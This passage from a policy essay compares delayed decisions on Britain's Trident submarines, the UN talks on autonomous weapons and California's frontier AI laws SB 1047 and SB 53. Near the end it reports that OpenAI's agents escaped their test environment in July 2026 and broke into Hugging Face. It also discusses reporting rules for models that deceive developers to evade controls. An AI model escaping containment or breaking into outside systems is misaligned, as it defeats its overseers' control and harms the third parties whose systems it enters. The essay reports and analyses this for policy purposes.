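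The government kept its date but changed the decision due then. It had planned a single main gate decision but dropped the idea in late 2015 as "not appropriate for a programme of this scale and complexity", according to BASIC's *Trident*. The Commons therefore voted on the policy, while ministers kept the power to release the money in stages. The motion promised annual reports but not another vote, which gave the Commons less control over later spending than the Bundestag's budget committee has over German attack drones.

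### What the postponement cost

In October 2010 a Labour member asked what the delay would cost, and Cameron answered that "overall the cost will be lower". On 8 November Fox gave an official estimate that keeping the Vanguards in service until 2028 would cost an extra £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2010). Both answers could be true, because Cameron was describing a package that also included fewer warheads. He expected it to save £1.2 billion and defer another £2 billion over ten years. In 2011 Jim Murphy, Labour's defence spokesman, asked whether the savings already allowed for the cost of the old submarines, and Fox's reply did not make this clear.

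The delay also affected the Astute class, the attack submarines that the same shipyard was building. If the yard had finished them on schedule, it would have run out of work before the new Trident submarines were ready to build. The ministry slowed their construction to fill the gap and to cut short-term spending. *The Major Projects Report 2011* (2011), from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, puts the extra cost of that year's slowdown at £266 million. It puts the total for slowing the Astutes over three years at nearly £1 billion, most of it from earlier decisions.

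Together, the old submarines and that year's Astute slowdown cost about £1.5 billion to £1.7 billion, roughly 6 to 8 percent of the £20 billion to £25 billion that Fox expected the new submarines to cost. Ainsworth put the cost of the delay closer to £2.5 billion, partly because he thought the shipyard would need an extra Astute to stay open. The auditors also warned that the navy would have too few attack submarines ready for operations for part of the following decade.

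Fox said in 2010 that nobody could yet tell whether the delay would raise the price of the new submarines themselves. By 2015 the estimate had reached £31 billion, with another £10 billion set aside for overruns. Inflation, design changes and the postponement may all have contributed to the increase, but these totals don't separate their effects.

The first new submarine, now called HMS Dreadnought, has since been delayed again, from 2028 to the early 2030s. The government announced this in 2015, after the Liberal Democrats had left office, so the coalition's bargain cannot be the whole explanation. The Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026) gives the ages of the Vanguards as 27 to 33 years, so all four have outlived their original design life, though the navy has kept up its patrols. A defence review in 2025 recommended that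 the government never extend the Dreadnoughts' service lives in the same way, "to avoid the costs of the past", and the government accepted this, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government again commits not to extend Dreadnought sub life*.

### How the British delay differed from the German one

| | German drones, from 2018 | British submarines, from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Question to study | The law and ethics of armed drones, with no test for when the study was complete | Three questions about alternatives to Trident |
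| Answer | A ministry report in 2020, after which the SPD's leaders said the debate had not happened | A published review in 2013, which the coalition parties debated the next day |
| Date for the decision | None | Around 2016 |
| Work in the meantime | Germany leased the drones but bought no missiles | Detailed design of the new submarines |
| Default outcome | The drones stay unarmed | The old submarines wear out with no replacement |

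Because design work went ahead, the Commons could still choose either way in 2016. Without it, opponents of Trident could have won by waiting, since the Vanguards would have worn out before anyone could replace them. But the spending favoured replacement. BASIC (2016) expected spending on the new submarines to reach £4.8 billion by that autumn, while nobody was developing a cruise missile warhead. Fallon could then cite the advanced state of the design as part of his case for going ahead. To keep the wait neutral, the government would have had to pay for early work on the alternative too, which would have been hard to justify after the review.

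Supporters of the submarines had good reason to think that the coalition chose 2016 to put off a quarrel until after the election. Harvey, a member of the government, had already indicated that the final decision would come then, and BASIC's *Prime Minister confirms Trident decision delayed “until around 2016”* explains that this would let the two parties fight over the issue. *Trident nuclear deterrent delay will cost up to £1.4 billion*, a Guardian report reprinted on the Conservative MP Julian Lewis's website, said the delay let Cameron steady the coalition. Fox blamed the budget, and the defence ministry had indeed reported a gap of up to £42 billion between its plans and its likely income over ten years. Both motives probably played a part in the choice of 2016.

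The bargain fits Simsek and Yildiz's model, in which two sides wait because each expects to be stronger after an election. Fox told the Commons he would be fighting for a Conservative majority, and a Liberal Democrat member predicted that his party would campaign in 2015 to cancel Trident.

The British officials reported 22 months before the next British election, whereas the SPD's working group reported after the German election of 2021. British voters could therefore learn what the alternatives would cost and where the parties stood before they voted. That makes postponing the decision until after an election easier to defend, even if the parties chose the date for their own convenience.

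The decision might not have been made on schedule if the 2015 election had gone differently. Lewis, the Conservative who reprinted the Guardian's report, called the postponement "appalling" in November 2010 because another parliament without a majority would let the Liberal Democrats demand cancellation in return for their support. By July 2016 the Conservatives had a majority and could decide without them.

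## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The UN forum on autonomous weapons decides by consensus, so it cannot settle a question by majority vote, the way the House of Commons settled the question of Britain's submarines in July 2016. Close to a hundred countries wanted the forum to start negotiating a treaty in November 2026. After a week in Geneva and a final session that ran all night, they accepted an agreement to keep talking until 2028.

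### A convention with 128 veto players

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members add rules for particular weapons in protocols, of which there are five, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Lex International, a group that campaigns for such treaties, publishes Løvold's reports on the Geneva talks. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, often cited as a ban that came before the weapon was used, had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. The most recent protocol dates from 2003 and covers unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

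The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision by objecting. Any agreement therefore has to suit the few states that most favour the status quo, and the states in the middle have little influence. Many other international forums can settle a dispute by vote, but the CCW cannot, even when the dispute is about its own agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there has turned "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

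### From guiding principles to a draft text

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Events in Focus (2026). The word "experts" is a little misleading, since the members are government delegations and they also work by consensus.

In 2019 the parties adopted a list of guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. While the group was still working on the list, Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that nothing in it pointed towards a binding instrument, although most states taking part had called for one. In December 2021, shortly before the previous review conference, the United States rejected binding rules and proposed a "code of conduct" instead, according to AFP's *US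 proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021).

In 2023 the parties gave the experts the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording postponed both the writing of a full text and the decision on whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The experts were to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and to report to the review conference in 2026.

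The Dutch chair of the group drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any government could therefore reopen a settled passage until the last day. The governments that did this most were not typical of the membership. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research, found that Russia spoke most often at the March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active states, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

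The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The fullest account of its contents is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents. The experts define an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without operator intervention. The definition excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the moment, so for now it does not cover Germany's attack drones. Under the report, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, area and duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too readily, and responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine.

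The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, pointed out that the experts had agreed on general principles of existing law but on no specific prohibition. It wanted to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and autonomous weapons that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text. One person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that American and Russian edits had amounted to "death by a thousand paper cuts".

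### How many states want a treaty

While the experts met in Geneva, the UN General Assembly in New York, which decides by majority, also took up the subject. In November 2023 its disarmament committee adopted a first resolution by 164 votes to 5, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty. On 29 October 2026 the same committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. Such General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the CCW was free to ignore it.

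Several counts of support are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Count | What those states did |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted for negotiations on "an instrument", which may or may not be binding |
| 130 | Have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, halfway through the November 2026 conference |
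| 76 | Said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text |

Of the 76 states, 70 belong to the CCW and make up just over half of its members. The count of 98 comes from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and includes states that were only open to negotiations, according to the legal news service Jurist. All the counts indicate a majority for a treaty, but the majority committed to a particular text was much narrower than the General Assembly vote suggests.

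### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the experts negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that delegates should deal with the remaining disagreements during the negotiation, not in another round of discussion. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document and five years to produce it.

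| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference lost its first day to an argument about who could speak. Russia wanted observer organisations to speak only at the end of the day, and it wanted any member state to be able to cut that session off if an observer became "politicised". Its target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. The EU's members refused these conditions, and the United States also objected to them. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, and the conference never adopted one. Russia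 had paralysed two CCW meetings on mines and unexploded munitions in the same way a few days earlier, so the dispute was probably not just a way to stop the talks on autonomous weapons. Even so, it used up time that only the states seeking a new mandate needed.

Most of what outsiders know about the closed sessions comes from diplomats who talked to reporters, and from Løvold. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no Russian reply in the Guardian report. Israel had signalled before the conference that it was reluctant to accept binding rules, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

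According to the Guardian, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, although China had abstained in New York three weeks earlier. China may really have changed its position. But under a consensus rule, a government can voice agreement without risk if it expects another to object, and China could safely expect Russia to do so.

The European position is also unclear. The Guardian listed European and NATO states, including Ukraine, as willing to have a protocol, but it listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. A government can hold both positions if it would rather have guidelines but would not block a treaty.

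Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed from Thursday evening to Saturday morning. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon a new version offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became a "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", presumed to be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text on the screen at about 2:00, states would negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions"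 had been removed. The conference adopted the result shortly before 5:00.

In veto player theory terms, the majority kept shifting its position until it reached the win set. The deadline put pressure only on treaty supporters. If the conference had ended without a mandate, the expert group would have had no task after 2026 and treaty supporters would have lost their forum, while Russia would have lost very little. Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources", but states accepted one.

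Under the mandate, the experts must draw up, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put it into practice. They must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing further. Their 2028 report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must also adopt the report by consensus, so a single state can block the recommendation. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

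Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, as did the Swiss foreign ministry in a statement quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The description has some merit, since the group has moved from principles to elements and now to an instrument, and it has two years for this stage, compared with three for the last. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by 2026, and the ICRC regretted the outcome. The parties' positions have not changed since 2023 on whether the rules will be binding, a question that has divided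 states for a decade.

### Why waiting helps the weapons

The call for more debate held back a weapon in Germany, but extending the talks in Geneva holds nothing back. Armies don't need a vote there before they build or use autonomous weapons, so they can continue while the talks go on.

This suits Germany now. Nine months after its budget committee approved the AI-guided attack drones, German diplomats were among those who preferred a non-binding agreement. Such an agreement would leave the Bundeswehr free to decide later how much of an attack to automate.

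Two more years matter more if armies are close to using such weapons widely. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and Brazil's delegate told the conference that the weapons were "already in use". Løvold cites reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. But activists cited by the Associated Press say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few places, not on a large scale. NPR reports that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely.

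If the cautious picture is right, a rule would be easiest to adopt in the years up to 2028. A state that has not yet bought autonomous weapons gives up little by accepting limits. Once it has trained units to use them, it has a reason to oppose limits. Delay can therefore create new opponents of a treaty, and under the consensus rule a single determined opponent can block one. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute adds that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or even build, so criminal groups and other non-state actors will have them too. A treaty between states would do little directly to stop this, though it might limit the supply.

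It is easier here than in Berlin to judge whether the delay was strategic. The United States said openly that it did not want binding rules, so its motive was clear. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, which may have been true, a tactic, or both. The best evidence is that Russia reportedly refused two phrases in the 2:00 text that only pointed towards limits, even though the text committed nobody to a treaty. More discussion would not have removed that kind of objection.

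### The case against a binding treaty

Some of the reluctant states' reasons are good. Russia and the United States both argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The US government's *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argues that what the law requires often depends on how an army uses a weapon, so states should clarify those requirements by studying how armies have used autonomous functions. The laws of war already forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit can hardly comply. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore mostly spell out an existing duty.

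The argument fails for the ICRC's other proposed ban, because existing law does not forbid a machine to select a soldier as its target, provided it selects correctly. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, calls leaving such life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a "moral red line" and says better technology cannot fix the problem. A state can disagree with her, but citing existing law does not answer her objection.

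The United States has also argued that states did not know what they were regulating. In 2023 the State Department said it was "not the right time" to begin negotiations because basic disagreements remained (Breaking Defense, 2023). In a 2024 submission to the UN, the US government said states disagreed about what the talks should produce because they had not agreed on the weapons' characteristics. This was a fair reason to wait, but it has been much weaker since September 2026, when the experts, including the Americans, agreed on a description of the weapons.

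By November, American officials were making different arguments. In their working paper for the conference, they argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. They also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Quick revision is an advantage in a field where software changes monthly, but it is a less convincing argument for a timetable that would have produced a first version at the end of 2029.

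The most serious objection is that a treaty would bind the wrong states. American officials feared in 2023 that it would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that comply. Japan's government made a similar point to the UN in 2024. It said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons without any human involvement, but wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and wanted all the countries with the advanced technology to take part. Its neighbours Russia, China and North Korea did not vote for the October resolution, and a treaty without them could bind Japan but not them.

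A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could stay out of one as easily as it could stay out of a treaty written elsewhere. The consensus rule does ensure that the major powers help write the text, which makes them more likely to accept it later, as they did with the ban on blinding lasers. But it also lets them prevent any text from being adopted. Since Russia could decline to join, a fear of being bound does not easily explain its objections. It may worry about the pressure that a widely accepted rule puts on outsiders, or about a norm that its critics could cite in later wars.

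### Making a treaty somewhere else

States have bypassed the CCW before when it was blocked. Talks there in 1996 produced only modest restrictions on landmines, and Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban. They finished it in under a year and signed it in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, after the CCW failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate on them. Willing states met in Oslo in February 2007 and adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, which is how long this one took. Before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a "parallel process" for autonomous weapons.

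In a separate process, members control the timetable and the text. They can vote, and they can write a clear ban where a consensus text would be heavily qualified. But they lose the countries that matter most on the battlefield. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The landmine ban has still had some effect outside its membership, since American forces hardly laid any anti-personnel mines after 1991. But in 2024 the United States supplied them to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Their withdrawal suggests that members under threat may leave a ban if a hostile neighbour has not joined it.

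Such a treaty would probably work less well for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Inspectors can count landmines and watch soldiers destroy them, but autonomy is largely software, which an army can change overnight in a drone that looks the same from outside. Landmines were also an old weapon that many armies could do without, whereas the major powers expect autonomous weapons to be important in their next war. A CCW protocol would also be hard to verify, but the states with the technology would at least have helped write the rules for checking compliance.

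The other way to avoid the veto is through the General Assembly, which can call a treaty conference by majority vote and would open the negotiations to all UN members. On the last day in Geneva, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair to protest the exclusion of countries that have not joined the CCW. The General Assembly has twice made a weapons treaty over the objections of powerful states. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China joined the treaty seven years later. In 2017 a conference called by the General Assembly adopted a ban on nuclear weapons with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

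The Arms Trade Treaty also shows the risk in this route. The General Assembly had told that conference to work by consensus, and negotiators failed twice under the rule before the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote. The states that voted for October's resolution would have to agree on majority voting at the outset, and some may refuse. They voted for "an instrument", and governments that want guidelines could leave once the majority began drafting prohibitions. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in Geneva are a better guide to who would stay than the October vote.

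Either route would also change the bargaining inside the CCW. A state that wants no rule loses nothing by blocking agreement when the only alternative is no rule. It would have something to lose if other states could write a treaty without it. The November mandate weakens the threat of an outside treaty for two years, because a cautious government can now say it would be wrong to start elsewhere before the experts report. The mandate does not oblige it to wait, though. CCW members went on discussing cluster munitions for three years after other states had adopted the Dublin treaty, and those talks collapsed in 2011 without a protocol.

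## California's frontier AI law and the study that followed a veto, 2024 to 2026

In California, a governor's demand for better evidence led to a law in a year, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have lasted twelve years without producing a binding rule. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier models and commissioned a study. On 29 September 2025 he signed another bill by the same author. The new law requires much less of AI companies, and the study accounts for only part of the difference.

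### What the vetoed bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, SB 1047. The text that both chambers passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a poorly supervised model committing crimes.

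Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released the model if the risk was "unreasonable". The bill did not require a licence, so the developer would have been the first to judge that risk. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the attorney general could have sued over violations. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

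An early version of SB 1047 passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). That analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of the risks. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, among the bill's supporters. Wiener argued that society usually waits for a technology to do harm before acting, and said, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen."

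Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought the bill (Gluck (2024), *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, an unusual step for a state bill. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have stifled innovation and thanked Newsom for the veto (CalChamber (2024)).

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. His main objection was that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill would put strict rules on even harmless uses of large models. He refused to accept a law that did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence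 of how AI's abilities were developing and where they were heading.

Wiener replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Both complaints could be right if the threshold was the problem, since a threshold based on what a model can do would cover dangerous small models and exempt harmless large ones. But a developer can test what a model can do only after training it, and several of SB 1047's duties began before training.

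Newsom called for evidence without saying how much would be enough, as the German coalition had done when it promised in 2018 to assess armed drones. But unlike the German parties, he named the people who would do the work. Wiener could also introduce a new bill in the next session without the governor's permission, whereas supporters of the German missiles needed the finance ministry to put their purchase before the budget committee.

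### What the expert group recommended

Newsom asked three people to lead the study: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Twenty others, all from universities or Carnegie, helped to write or advise. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments through an online form, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version came out on 17 June, less than nine months after the veto.

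In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) could not tell Newsom how AI would develop. They relied heavily on an international survey of the science by 96 experts, which found that experts disagreed about whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. They also took from it the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made early, on thin evidence, may turn out useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

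They proposed laws that would produce the evidence. AI companies hold much of it and publish only part. In an index for 2024, 14 developers averaged 47 percent for openness about their models' risks and 31 percent for openness about their efforts to reduce those risks. If that is right, a legislature that waits for evidence before making rules may wait a long time, because no rule requires the companies to provide it.

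The group therefore recommended that developers publish their safety practices and test results, that outside researchers get legal protection when they test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. It also recommended thresholds that suit a law's purpose and that officials can revise as the technology changes. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. None of their eight principles mentions a duty to be able to shut a model down, a ban on risky releases or liability for harm.

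After the public comment, the group sharpened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power. It also put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that serious reports would not get lost among many minor ones.

### The models released in the meantime

By default, developers released models whenever they chose during the study, without the duties in SB 1047. The group's report shows how much changed in those months. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

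These warnings are public because the companies chose to publish them, so the public had some information even in the year without a law. SB 1047 probably would not have stopped the releases, since each developer would have judged its own model first. But it would have required developers to let the attorney general read their full safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Those duties would have started in January 2025, a year before the corresponding parts of SB 53.

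Some evidence for Newsom's objection also emerged that year. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025, as proof that small developers can build highly influential and potentially risky models. A law aimed only at the biggest spenders could miss such developers.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a smaller bill of his, into a transparency bill for the largest developers. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the additions as drawn from the group's recommendations. Two of the organizations that had protested the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) sponsored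 the new bill.

The signed text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies most duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
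|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Test for critical harm before release, with no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a summary of risk assessments at release, with no ban on release |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Shutdown | Ability to halt training and every copy under the developer's control | None |
| Liability | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
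| Safety framework | Written before training, published with redactions, open in full to the attorney general | Published with redactions, and the developer must follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and mostly only after death, injury or catastrophe |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

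Liability changes the most. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation falls from $100 million to $1 million. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

The state can fine a company for breaking the promises in its published framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls this an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

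SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. The expert group had urged lawmakers to take internal use into account, which matters for models that a company never releases.

### Whether the study or the companies shaped the law

There is good evidence that the study shaped SB 53. The legislature's findings cite the expert group. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), its sponsors match the bill's provisions on published frameworks, test summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers to passages in the group's report. Another match is harder to attribute to advocacy. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's thresholds every year, considering whether a developer can know in advance that the law covers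 it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed almost exactly these criteria. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law's measures as "evidence-generating transparency", which is the group's idea.

But SB 53 departs from the study's advice mostly in ways that suit the companies. The law requires no audit, though the group called independent assessment of risks "essential", and it includes a threshold based on company size, which the group had cautioned against. The group also wanted officials to be able to revise thresholds quickly. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney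 general power to make such rules, but the final version removed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes how late amendments also narrowed the group of protected employees. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. But that law may not protect an engineer outside the risk team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

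Newsom's main public objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, which covers only the largest models of the richest companies. His decisive objection in 2024 was therefore probably to what SB 1047 demanded of the companies it covered. It is also possible, though less likely, that he came to see a narrow law as an acceptable first step, and the legislature's findings do say that smaller developers may need a law later.

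The companies did not get everything they wanted. The Senate analysis lists eight organisations opposed to SB 53, including the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. Chamber of Progress, an industry association, objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that publishing safety details would help competitors and attackers. Industry also supplied at least a quarter of the comments the study received, so the study's influence and the industry's are not fully separate. There is no public evidence of how far Newsom's views were his own. On balance, the study accounts for most of what SB 53 contains. Opposition accounts for most of the omissions, including the shutdown duty, the release ban and the heavy penalties, which the experts had not advised against.

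The study still helped Wiener. After the report, Newsom could hardly justify vetoing a bill based on his own experts' advice by saying that it lacked evidence. Newsom was a veto player, meaning that his agreement was necessary, and the report made it clearer which bills he would accept.

### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The large developers' frameworks are public, but their incident reports and summaries of internal risks are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet count the filings. The state Department of Justice, which enforces the law, estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year under an earlier version.

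SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's definitions may explain this conclusion. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

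Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. The bill's text supports him on this point. It would have required a report when a model acted on its own, "other than at the request of a user", or when important controls failed, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting.

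The expert group is partly responsible for this gap, since it recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident. It also recommended that officials review the definition regularly and widen it as they learned from the reports. SB 53 adopted a narrow definition but left it out of the Department of Technology's annual review, which covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer.

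California has not relied on SB 53 alone. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). That claim does not depend on whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

Some of the experts whose report informed the law now want it strengthened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a review Carnegie published in November, concludes that California must improve its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the expert group's report. Officials still have to settle basic matters such as which companies the law covers and how detailed a framework must be. Some of the review's contributors have since taken jobs at companies the law may bind,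 including Cuéllar, who is now at Anthropic.

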